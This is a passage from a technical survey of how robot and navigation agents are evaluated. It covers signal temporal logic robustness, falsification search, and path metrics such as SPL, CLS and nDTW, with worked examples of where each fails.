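| Distance from person (m) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Margin over 0.5 m | 1.6 | 0.9 | **0.2** | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Distance from dock (m) | 9.0 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Margin under 0.1 m | −8.9 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −0.2 | **0.04** |

"Always" takes the minimum of the person margins, so $\rho(\varphi_1) = 0.2$. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the dock margins, so $\rho(\varphi_2) = 0.04$. The value for both rules together is the smaller of the two, 0.04. A run passes if this value is positive and fails if it is negative. If the robot's closest distance to the person had been 0.4 m, $\rho(\varphi_1)$ would have been −0.1 and the run would have failed. The theory leaves the verdict open at exactly zero, but the robot studies below count zero as a pass. The deviation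 measure is $\max(0, -\rho)$, with a threshold of zero.

The size of the robustness value is a margin for measurement error. The verdict on $\varphi_1$ would not change if every recorded distance were wrong by less than 0.2 m. Fainekos and Pappas prove that this size is never larger than the true margin, though it can be smaller. For example, the rule "always $x \ge 0$ or $x \le 0$" has robustness 0 on a signal that stays at 0, although no disturbance could break it.

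The guarantee covers only the recorded moments. In the table these are ten seconds apart, so the robot could have hit the person and moved away again between two of them. Fainekos and Pappas show that a requirement met with some margin at the samples is also met between them if the signal cannot move further than that margin in the gaps. If the distance between robot and person changes by at most 1 m/s, recording it every 0.1 s can miss a dip of at most 0.05 m, so a margin of 0.2 m is safe.

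### Searching for violations

Robustness values can help a tester decide where to look for a failure, which a bare pass cannot. If the robustness falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the simulated person walks faster, an even faster person is the obvious next test. Researchers call the automated version of this search falsification. S-TaLiRo, which Fainekos helped develop, and Breach, by Donzé, apply it to simulated models of control systems. They run a simulation, compute the robustness, change the inputs or parameters to lower it, and repeat until it becomes negative or time runs out. Donzé and Maler also compute how sensitive the robustness is to each parameter, which indicates how to change the parameters to lower it.

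*Specification-based Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents AVUnit, which tests driving software in traffic scenes that the tester describes, against rules the tester writes in signal temporal logic (STL). A genetic algorithm simulates a set of variants of a scene, favours those with low robustness as parents of the next set, and saves every variant with negative robustness, which means it broke the rules. The rules can use privileged information, such as one requiring that whenever another car is within 50 m, the software's perception of it differs from the simulator's record by less than 1. AVUnit found 19 kinds of issues in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, mostly at complex intersections and during lane changes.

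Traffic law is a natural source of rules. *LawBreaker* formalised China's traffic laws and found 14 violations in Apollo and 173 test cases that caused accidents. *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024) uses a greedy search to place bins, benches and trees along the road so that the car comes closer to breaking such a law.

A search will find mistakes in the rule as readily as mistakes in the robot. In another AVUnit example, the car must always stay at least 1 m from a particular vehicle. But the other vehicles follow their own routes, and the simulation doesn't guarantee that they avoid collisions. If that vehicle hits the car from behind at a red light, the car violates the rule despite doing nothing wrong. The rule about people has the same flaw, because anyone can walk up to a parked robot. The search tends to find these cases because they have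 low robustness, so someone has to look at the violations before counting them as failures. A better rule about people would require the robot to stand still whenever a person is within 0.5 m.

### How well the value judges a run

A robot that passes a person once at 0.7 m gets the same robustness, 0.2, as one that follows the person at 0.7 m for a full minute. Donzé and Maler give a similar example for "eventually", in which three signals get the same value because they reach the same peak, although one is positive for much of the allowed interval, one has only a short spike, and one almost misses the deadline. In the table above, the robot reaches the dock in the last ten seconds, but the margin of 0.04 m does not show that it was nearly late. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changes.

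In practice, some violations last much longer than others. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied STL rules to rollouts of vision-language-action models on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks. When a LIBERO rollout broke a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit was typically a single control step. When a robot pushed an object it should have left alone, the object typically stayed out of place for over 40 steps. A single step above the force limit is enough to fail the run, but it is weak evidence of a hard impact because contact forces in a simulator are partly products of the physics engine.

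To address this, *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes averaging over time. But a plain average can't give the verdict. If the closest approach in the table had been 0.3 m, the average margin would still be about +1.0 m. It is safer to take the verdict from the worst moment and use other numbers to grade the run. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), for example, reports a cumulative safety cost and the time a robot spends exposed to risk.

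Another weakness is that "and" takes the minimum of quantities in different units. A contact force 50 N over its limit has a robustness of −50, and an object that the robot pushed 3 mm too far has −3, but this doesn't make the first violation worse. Fan and colleagues rescale each violation with a second, severe limit $s$ beyond the permitted limit $\tau$:

$$\text{severity} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{|s - \tau|}\right).$$

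Their limits are 200 and 400 N for contact force, and 5 and 10 mm for the displacement of an object. A force of 250 N scores 0.25 and a displacement of 8 mm scores 0.6, which reverses their order. They warn that equal scores do not mean equal harm. The rescaling affects rankings and searches but not verdicts, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign. In AVUnit's perception rule, however, the choice of weights can change the verdict, because the rule adds weighted errors in position, orientation, velocity and shape before comparing the sum with 1.

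Rules with a condition can also be satisfied vacuously. An example is "whenever a person is within 2 m, drive no faster than 0.3 m/s". Because "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the rule's robustness at each moment is $\max(d_{\text{person}} - 2,\; 0.3 - v)$. A robot that meets someone at 1 m and slows to 0.1 m/s scores 0.2. A robot that speeds through a hall where the nearest person is 10 m away gets a much higher score of 8, although the run never tested the rule.

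Fan and colleagues partly address this problem by applying each rule only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, they don't limit how far the robot can tilt a held object when it has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. The exemption lasts for the whole rollout, so tipping the bottle on the way to the rack isn't counted as a violation. Even when a rule suits the task, its condition may never become true in a particular run. A tester can record whether it did and, if not, report the pass as untested.

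### Formulas for learned robot policies

Fan and colleagues tested 24 models with eight families of rules covering contact forces, displaced objects, tilting, slipping, joint torque and self-collision. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks on average, but 18–28% of their rollouts broke a rule. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of the successful rollouts broke a rule. In a small pilot on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

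These rates count violations of the rules as written, and some of the violations may be errors of the oracle. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every model broke a rule. Perhaps no model has learned to do the task gently, or perhaps it can't be done without the contact that the rule forbids. The 200 N limit comes from a technical specification for robots that touch people, and Fan and colleagues apply it to furniture as well.

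In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the model the formula as an input. Their simulated drone had to fly to several regions of a warehouse in order while satisfying an STL rule about its position. The original model, which never received the rules, satisfied them in 41.3% of rollouts. After training on pairs of runs, one that satisfied the rule and one that broke it, the model satisfied the rules in 82.0% of rollouts. Its success rate at the navigation task fell slightly, from 90.5% to 89.0%.

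They also trained a model to maximise robustness directly. With the stronger of two settings, its average robustness was 2.33, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on pairs. But this model satisfied the rule slightly less often, in 78.8% of rollouts, and completed the navigation task in only 45.0%. A larger margin above zero is evidently a weak indicator of whether the drone completed its task, so robustness is a poor score for ranking runs that already pass.

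*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to write the formula from the instruction, and a conventional motion planner to carry it out with a robot arm. On 49 LIBERO tasks with added constraints, such as waiting times and areas to avoid, the system completed the task without a violation in 80% of cases. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, did so in 14%, but it had to work from camera images while STeP read object positions from the simulator. A version of STeP in which GPT-5.4 wrote a cost function instead of a formula succeeded in 20%. STeP broke a constraint in the other 20% of its cases, and this figure doesn't separate violations caused by a wrong formula from those caused by the robot failing to follow a correct one.

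STeP also uses robustness while the robot is moving. A goal such as "Reach the dock" has a negative value for most of a successful run, as in the table above. Torshizi and colleagues therefore raise an alarm on a low value only for safety rules and clear failures, such as an object slipping from the gripper. For a goal, they wait until its deadline has passed.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to turn requirements into formulas, and not all of them translate easily. Among the requirements Chur and colleagues list for their restaurant robot, "shall not exceed the maximum safety velocity of 0.8 m/s" is almost a formula already. But "shall not crash into people" needs a definition of a crash, and "put dirty dishes and cutlery in the sink" needs a signal that is true when a dish is dirty.

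Ordinary words can also imply timing without stating it, and *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives "unless" as an example. "Keep the gripper closed unless someone presses the release button" is easily mistranslated with "until", which requires someone to press the button eventually. An oracle with that formula would fail every run in which nobody pressed it.

Language models can write the formulas, though not yet reliably. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, compared commercial models with a small model that they had trained for the job. They used an older set of English requirements, DeepSTL, and their own STL-Bench, which includes physical units and arithmetic. Its requirements cover several engineering fields, not only robotics. The table gives the share of correct formulas:

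| | DeepSTL, automatic check | STL-Bench in English, automatic check | STL-Bench in English, human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' model | 81% | 51% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 26% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 22% | – |

The automatic check compares each formula with a reference, so it can reject a correct formula that is written differently, just as comparing a robot's run with a single recording can reject a correct run. It seems to have rejected many correct formulas from Claude, since people who judged a random sample of 100 accepted twice the share. The paper's own model scored barely higher under human judgement, probably because its training had taught it the expected form. Even by human judgement, about half the formulas were wrong. The commercial models invented operators, mishandled unit conversions and confused signals. Newer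 models may do better, and STeP makes the task easier by having GPT-5.4 choose from a fixed list of predicates.

A formula can be valid STL and still misstate the requirement. If a model writes $F$ instead of $G$ in the rule about people, the robot in the first table scores 1.9 instead of 0.2, and a robot that knocked the person over would also pass, as long as it was at least 0.5 m away at some other moment. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods struggle to spot such errors. It has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and it discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. A tester who can't read the formula could also test it on a recorded run in which the robot bumps into someone, and check that the run fails.

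## Measuring distance from a reference route, detection, description or action

A temporal formula sets limits on a robot's behaviour, but testers often also have an example of what the robot should have done. Navigation datasets contain a reference route for each instruction, and image datasets contain a labelled box around each object. The oracle must measure deviation from the reference in a way that suits the kind of output. CanTest, a testing tool by Chen and colleagues, uses several measures because it compares boxes for perception, texts for memory, routes for planning and single actions for decisions.

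### Distance to the goal and length of the path

Much research on vision-and-language navigation uses Room-to-Room (R2R), which contains 21,567 English instructions for 7,189 routes through 90 scanned environments. A rollout normally counts as a success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal.

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended two conditions for such a check. The agent must signal that it has finished, so that passing the goal on the way elsewhere does not count. The distance must be measured along the shortest walkable path, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall can be a metre from the goal in a straight line but far from it on foot. Their default radius was twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 m in their scenarios. The 3 m radius is much more lenient, and an agent told to stop beside the sink could meet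 it while standing at the other end of the bathroom.

Requiring the agent to stop at the goal can change the result considerably. When Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed an agent's memory of earlier observations in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, its average path grew from 17 to 39 m. The agent came within range of the goal in 47.5% of rollouts, up from 32.8%, but stopped there in 19.0%, down from 26.3%.

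Anderson and colleagues also introduced success weighted by path length (SPL). If the shortest path to the goal has length $\ell$ and the agent's own path has length $p$, the score of one rollout is

$$\text{SPL} = \begin{cases} \ell \,/ \max(\ell, p) & \text{if the rollout succeeded} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent's SPL is its average score over all its rollouts. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that fails half the time and takes the shortest path in the other half.

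SPL depends on the length of the agent's path, but not on where the path goes. Suppose a square counter fills the space from (0, −2) to (4, 2), in metres. The agent starts at the middle of the counter's left side, (0, 0), and the goal is at the middle of its right side, (4, 0). The reference route goes round the top, through (0, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2). The agent goes round the bottom, through (0, −2), (2, −2) and (4, −2). Both routes are 8 m long and no shorter one exists, so the agent's SPL is 1.

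Time does not affect SPL either. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that an agent can pause or turn on the spot without lowering its score, while a robot that takes a wide, smooth curve scores lower even if it arrives sooner. The same detour also lowers SPL more on a short route, according to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020). One extra metre lowers the score to 0.67 on a 2 m route but only to 0.95 on a 20 m route, so SPL values from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable.

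The worst problem with using SPL for an agent that follows instructions is that the described route may not be the shortest. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) gives an example in which an agent that ignores the instruction and heads straight for the goal gets an SPL of 1.0, while one that stays close to the winding route in the instruction gets 0.17. This problem rarely shows in R2R because all its reference routes are shortest paths. *Room-Across-Room* (2020) presents RxR, a larger dataset whose designers deliberately favoured routes that are not the shortest. *PRET* (2024) leaves SPL out of its RxR results for this reason, but *SpaceVLN* (2026) still treats success rate and SPL as its primary metrics on both datasets.

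Some recent benchmarks change the SPL formula. In *VLN-NF* (2026), the object in the instruction may not exist, and the agent has to search the room and report "found" or "not found". Ordinary SPL would favour an agent that stops at the door without searching, so the benchmark multiplies the score by a factor that falls when the agent explores less than the reference does. *SeqWalker* (2026) prints SPL as the success rate times $TL/TL_{ref}$. If $TL$ is the length of the agent's path, as the abbreviation usually means, a longer detour raises the score, although SPL is meant to penalise detours.

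### Coverage of the reference route

Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score (CLS) to measure whether the agent kept to the described route. Let $R$ be the points of the reference route, $P$ the agent's path, $d(r, P)$ the distance from a reference point to the nearest point of that path, $PL$ the length of a path, and $d_{th}$ the success radius. Then

$$PC = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e^{-d(r,P)/d_{th}}, \qquad EPL = PC \cdot PL(R),$$

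$$\text{CLS} = PC \cdot \frac{EPL}{EPL + |EPL - PL(P)|}.$$

$PC$ is the coverage. A reference point adds 1 to the sum if the agent passed through it and 0.37 if the agent's closest approach was 3 m. $EPL$ is the expected path length for that coverage, so an agent that covered half the route should have walked half the route's length. The last fraction lowers the score if the agent walked more or less than $EPL$.

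In the counter example, the agent misses the three upper points by straight-line distances of 2, 2.8 and 2 m. Its coverage is 0.68, which makes the expected length 5.5 m. It walked 8 m, so the length factor is also 0.68 and the CLS is about 0.47.

Jain and colleagues joined pairs of R2R routes into a dataset called Room-for-Room (R4R) to get routes that are not shortest paths. In the unseen buildings, its routes are 20 m long on average, although the goal is only 10 m from the start. They rewarded one agent for reaching the goal and another for a high CLS. The goal-seeking agent had a CLS of 20.4% whether it received the whole instruction or only the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so it made little use of the route description. The agent rewarded for CLS scored 34.6% with the whole instruction and 25.3% with only the last five tokens.

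CLS does not measure the order in which the agent visits the points. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, give the example of a robot that should pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom before picking up the newspaper gets the same CLS as one that follows the correct order. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) still reports CLS, but most of the recent evaluations discussed below instead use the measure that Ilharco and colleagues proposed.

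### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) comes from speech processing, where it can align two recordings of a word spoken at different speeds. For routes, it pairs the points of the reference with the points of the agent's path. Every point must belong to at least one pair, the two starts must be paired, as must the two ends, and the pairing may never go backwards along either route. The DTW distance is the smallest total distance between paired points across all such pairings.

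The number of possible pairings grows very quickly with the length of the routes, but the algorithm doesn't have to try them all:

1. Make a table with a row for each reference point $r_i$ and a column for each agent point $q_j$. Add an extra row 0 and column 0 filled with infinity, except for $C_{0,0} = 0$.
2. Fill in the table row by row. Each cell is the distance between its two points plus the smallest of the three neighbouring cells above, to the left and diagonally above left:

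$$C_{i,j} = \delta(r_i, q_j) + \min(C_{i-1,j},\; C_{i,j-1},\; C_{i-1,j-1})$$

3. Read DTW from the last cell.

A diagonal step moves forward on both routes, and a step down or to the right moves forward on one while the other waits. With straight-line distances, the two routes round the counter give this table:

| | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (2, −2) | (4, −2) | (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **0** | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
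| (0, 2) | 2.0 | **4.0** | 6.5 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| (2, 2) | 4.8 | 6.5 | **8.0** | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| (4, 2) | 9.3 | 10.5 | 10.9 | **12.0** | 12.9 |
| (4, 0) | 13.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 | **12.0** |

The best pairing matches each upper point with the one directly below it. The points in three of the pairs are 4 m apart and the routes coincide at both ends, so DTW is 12 m.

A longer route has more pairs and therefore a larger DTW. Ilharco and colleagues divide by the number of reference points $|R|$ and by the success radius, then convert the result to a score between 0 and 1:

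$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R| \cdot d_{th}}\right)$$

For the counter this is $\exp(-12/(5 \cdot 3))$, or about 0.45. A second version, SDTW, equals this value for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one.

The result also depends on how the tester measures distance. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are 4 m apart in a straight line, but the counter is between them, so the walk is 8 m. Ilharco and colleagues recommend using walking distances where there are obstacles. With walking distances, DTW rises to 16 and nDTW falls to 0.34.

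For comparison, here are the scores of an agent that never leaves the start:

| | SPL | CLS | nDTW, straight line | nDTW, walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the reference route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent goes round the bottom | 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Agent never moves | 0 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

nDTW with straight-line distances scores an agent that reached the goal barely higher than one that never moved. SDTW separates the two because it gives the motionless agent 0.

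### When the penalty is right

Whether 0.45 is a fair score depends on the instruction. If the instruction was "walk round the counter, keeping it on your right", the agent disobeyed it from the first step, and 0.45 is if anything too high. If it was "go to the other side of the counter", the agent did everything asked of it, and any pass threshold above 0.45 would wrongly fail it. nDTW is the same in both cases because it is calculated from the reference route and not the instruction.

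If the instruction allows more than one route, the tester can supply several reference routes and keep the best score. The agent scores 1 if the set includes both ways around the counter. This works for a counter, but a building with many rooms and corridors can have a very large number of acceptable routes.

Most real instructions lie between these extremes. *Room-Across-Room* notes that people tend to describe routes room by room, as in "exit through the carved wooden door on the other side of the room". Such an instruction specifies the door but not the path to it. An agent that stays 2 m to the side of the reference route in a large room has usually done nothing wrong, but the same deviation near two neighbouring doors can put it in the wrong room. *VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes both tasks with step-by-step instructions and tasks that describe only the target. A reference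 route is a fair standard for the first kind of task, but it is only one possible route for the second.

Successful agents sometimes stray from the reference route. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra three times on each of 100 tasks from R2R-CE, a version of R2R in which agents move freely instead of jumping between fixed points. At its highest reasoning setting, the model succeeded in 244 of 300 rollouts (81.3%). The successful rollouts had a median nDTW of 90–91%, but 22 of them scored below 50%.

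One of the 22 had to go from a kitchen through a small living area to the bedroom on the left. The model entered a bedroom, checked it against the instruction, went back to the kitchen and then found the right one. It stopped 0.7 m from the goal with an nDTW of 27.5%. Most people would call this a success with a detour. Among successful rollouts in which the model noticed a problem and changed its route or movement, the median nDTW ranged from 9% to 44% across runs. An oracle that required an nDTW of 50% would fail many of the rollouts in which the agent corrected its own mistake.

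### Agreement with human judgement

Ilharco and colleagues tested their measure against people's preferences. They generated random paths on a 15-by-15 grid of points and put them into 505 sets, each with one blue reference path and five orange alternatives. Nine people ranked the orange paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to take the blue one. For each set, the researchers checked which of two measures correlated better with the human ranking.

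| Comparison | Sets won | Sets lost |
|---|---|---|
| nDTW against CLS | 162 | 46 |
| nDTW against distance from the goal | 254 | 9 |
| SDTW against SPL | 219 | 17 |
| SDTW against success rate | 219 | 16 |

These are clear wins, but they show only which measure was closer to the human ranking, not how close it was. The question told the raters that the robot had been instructed to take the blue path, so the study is good evidence for nDTW when the instruction names the route. It does not test instructions that name only a destination, such as "go to the other side of the counter". The raters also saw the paths on an abstract grid, so they could not tell whether a deviation led through a flower bed or the wrong door.

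In the *NaviTrace* (2025) benchmark, models draw a path onto an image. The score combines dynamic time warping (DTW) with the error at the endpoint and with penalties that depend on what the path crosses and on whether the traveller is, for example, a person, a wheeled robot or a cyclist. It correlates more strongly with human preference than DTW alone does.

### What an average nDTW can hide

Peng and colleagues compared several navigation agents on R2R-CE using language models of similar size, with 8 billion parameters:

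| | Success rate | SPL | nDTW | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' agent | 26.3% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 17.0 m |
| CA-Nav | 24.3% | 9.7% | 16.2% | 27.8 m |
| SmartWay | 17.8% | 13.4% | 38.0% | 15.8 m |
| Open-Nav | 10.7% | 9.3% | 43.0% | 7.6 m |

Open-Nav has the highest nDTW and the lowest success rate. Every additional point on a path adds a pair to DTW, so an agent that wanders far from the reference accumulates a larger total than one that stops early. In another test, Peng and colleagues kept only the last part of the instruction in 174 tasks. Their agent's success rate fell from 29.3% to 18.1%, but its nDTW rose from 35.4% to 39.0%. Shorter paths are a more likely explanation for the rise than closer adherence to the described route, because the agent no longer had that description and its average path fell from 19.4 to 11.3 m.

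The spacing of the recorded points may also contribute. The nDTW formula divides only by the number of reference points, so the score can depend on how densely the agent's path is recorded, although Ilharco and colleagues describe it as insensitive to point density. Suppose an agent follows the reference route round the counter exactly and the simulator records its position every 0.25 m. The path then has 33 points and the reference has 5. Most of the agent's points lie between two reference points, up to 1 m from the nearer one, and these distances add up to a DTW of 16. The nDTW is 0.34, the same as for an agent that goes the wrong way round when walking distances are used. The medians of 90% in Dai and colleagues' results would hardly be possible with so sparse a reference, so their reference routes must have much denser points. Open-Nav takes 6 large steps per rollout on average and CA-Nav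 takes 215 small ones. If the evaluation recorded one position per step, part of the gap in the table would come from the difference in the number of recorded points.

Published definitions of nDTW also differ. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls $|R|$ the length of the reference trajectory. Reading that as 8 m instead of 5 points would raise the score for the counter from 0.45 to 0.61. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) uses the name nDTW for a different formula, 1 minus a ratio of two distances. *IndoorUAV* (2025), a benchmark for indoor drones, includes the drone's heading in the score for its short tasks.

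Even with the standard formula, average nDTW is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completed. In another test of GPT-6-Astra, *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026), the model succeeded in 52% of 50 R2R-CE tasks with an nDTW of 70.8%. At the medium reasoning setting, Dai and colleagues measured almost the same nDTW, 70.5%, with a success rate of 75.7%. The two studies used different tasks and different software around the model, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the nDTW values give no indication of the difference in success. Ilharco and colleagues recommended SDTW as the single summary for leaderboards, but both GPT-6-Astra studies, like Peng and colleagues, report plain nDTW next to the success rate. Dai and colleagues also report nDTW separately for successful rollouts, which makes it much easier to interpret.

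### Overlap between boxes

When an agent reports the objects it sees, it usually draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. The standard comparison with a labelled box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the label is a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the agent's box is the same size but 2 pixels further right, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Evaluators often require at least 0.5. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) notes that KITTI, a driving dataset, requires 0.7 for cars, so this box would fall just short.

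A fixed IoU threshold is strictest for small objects. For a square box with sides of $s$ pixels, a sideways error of 2 pixels gives an IoU of $(s-2)/(s+2)$. This is 0.96 for a box 100 pixels wide, 0.5 for 6 pixels and 0.33 for 4. An error that makes no difference when detecting a nearby fridge therefore causes the detection of a light switch across the room to fail, although the agent may have located the switch well enough to walk up to it.

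IoU is also 0 for all boxes that don't overlap. An agent that places a cup just beside its true position gets the same score as one that places it at the opposite edge of the image. Generalised IoU, which Rezatofighi and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds the smallest enclosing shape $C$, usually a box:

$$\text{GIoU}(A,B) = \text{IoU}(A,B) - \frac{|C| - |A \cup B|}{|C|}.$$

For two 10 by 10 boxes side by side with a gap of 2 pixels, $C$ is 22 by 10 and the score is −20/220, or −0.09. With a gap of 80 pixels it is −0.8. The extra term is useful in a search that has to measure whether a detection is getting worse, but it does not change a verdict with a threshold of 0.5, because GIoU is never higher than IoU. The term is also zero when one box lies inside the other, as *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) points out, so a small box gets the same score in the centre of the label as in a corner.

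IoU gives every part of the box equal weight, but the most important part of an object depends on the task. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, describes a self-driving car that detects only the rear end of a truck ahead. If the truck is 12 m long and the car detects the last 3 m, the IoU is 0.25 and the centres of the boxes are 4.5 m apart. The detection fails the common thresholds of 0.5 IoU and 2 m between centres. The oracle records two mistakes, a missed truck and an object that doesn't exist, even though the car has correctly located the rear end, which determines where it has to stop.

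People also prefer some boxes to others with the same IoU. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues, 2022) asked more than 70 participants to judge boxes in photographs. At IoU values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, participants preferred a box that was too large to one that was too small, and for objects with a distinct front they preferred a box that covered the front. That last preference would not help with the truck, because the car behind it needs a box that covers the rear.

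A predicted box can also pass without touching the object. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) shows a prediction that clears an overlap threshold of 0.3 but misses the object, because the object fills only part of its labelled box. A broom leaning diagonally against a wall would have this problem, and a robot that reached for the middle of the predicted box might miss the broom.

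The route-following benchmarks described above score where the agent went, not what it detected, so they make little use of overlap between boxes. An agent can misidentify every object and still pass if it stops in the right place.

### Similarity between descriptions

An agent may also describe in words what it sees or remembers, and the oracle then compares that description with a reference description. The oldest automatic measures count shared words or phrases. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) uses four of these, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, to score route instructions written by a model. It also tests whether the instructions help to train better navigation agents, which is a more direct test of their quality.

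Counting the words a description shares with a reference can rank a wrong description above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "the green door is on the left of the sofa". The agent's description "the green door is on the right of the sofa" shares nine of its ten words with the reference but would send a robot the wrong way. "A sofa stands to the right of a green door" is correct and shares only five.

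Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead of words. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Embedding similarity handles synonyms well, so "couch" and "sofa" get similar embeddings. But "left" and "right" also tend to get similar embeddings because they appear in the same kinds of sentences, and two full descriptions that differ only in that word are usually even more similar. A correct description can also score low if it is much shorter than the reference. For example, an agent that remembers only the green door it needs may score low against a reference that lists all the furniture in the room.

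A tester can instead ask a language model to rate the similarity from 0 to 1. The tester can specify in the prompt what matters for the task, for example directions but not colours, which cosine similarity cannot take into account. The scores have no fixed unit, so 0.7 from one model and prompt may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

Such a rater's errors can also be mistaken for the agent's. Peng and colleagues had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 200 instructions, and used model-based review to check that the meaning was unchanged. AwareVLN, a model trained for navigation, succeeded on 59% of the original tasks and on 50% when the paraphrase described the landmarks differently. They interpret the drop as sensitivity to wording. If the review missed some descriptions that fit the wrong landmark, those faulty paraphrases would account for part of the drop.

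### Matching actions

Navigation agents often choose from a short list of actions, such as moving forward by 0.25 m, turning left or right by 15°, or stopping. The simplest oracle scores a step 1 if the agent's action matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. It needs no distance function or threshold.

However, different actions can have the same effect. A robot that has to turn round can make twelve left turns or twelve right turns and end up in the same place facing the same way, yet none of the twelve actions match. Exact matching also treats all mismatches alike, whether the robot turned 15° too far or drove down the stairs. Comparing the robot's position and heading after the actions, instead of the actions themselves, avoids much of this problem.

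Success weighted by edit distance (SED) compares whole routes by counting the moves between points that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the agent's route into the reference. Failed rollouts score 0. Jain and colleagues show one agent that runs alongside the reference without using the same points and another that strays much further. Both have an SED of 0, but their CLS values are 0.89 and 0.48, respectively. Ilharco and colleagues report a higher SED on R4R for a random agent (16.5%) than for their trained agents (9.4% and 9.6%). That comparison is doubtful because SED cannot, by definition, exceed the success rate, which was 13.7% for the random agent.

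Once an agent departs from a recorded list of actions, the rest of the list no longer fits its situation. An agent that has missed a turn should go back, but the next action on the list may be "forward". One solution is to test offline, at positions taken from the expert's route, where every recorded action still applies. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* reports results both for this kind of test and for agents that navigate on their own. The offline test can't show whether an agent recovers from a mistake, because the agent never leaves the expert's route.

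Some oracles also compare an agent's internal decisions with a reference. *SeqWalker* counts how often an agent selects the correct part of the instruction to work on. The agents it compares against don't select parts, so they score 0 however well they navigate.

Exact matching works best when the instruction specifies the action. Peng and colleagues took 82 tasks that begin with a turn, reversed the direction in the instruction and checked which way the agent turned. AwareVLN turned the instructed way in 91.5% of the original tasks and 43.9% of the reversed ones. It apparently often chose its first turn based on how the building looked instead of on the instruction, and checking that turn was enough to reveal this.

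## Expected outputs from an expert and from the agent's own execution

A recorded route is little use once an agent leaves it, but a planner can calculate a new route from the agent's current position. In a simulator the planner can read the full map, so it can supply an expected output at every step of a rollout. Researchers usually call a program in this role an expert.

Some experts only search a map for the shortest path. Others are scripts with hand-written rules, such as PDM-Lite, which drives cars in the CARLA simulator. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes how PDM-Lite finds a route along the lanes, bends it around obstacles and brakes when it predicts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of other road users. For perception, the expert can be a stronger model that labels the same camera image.

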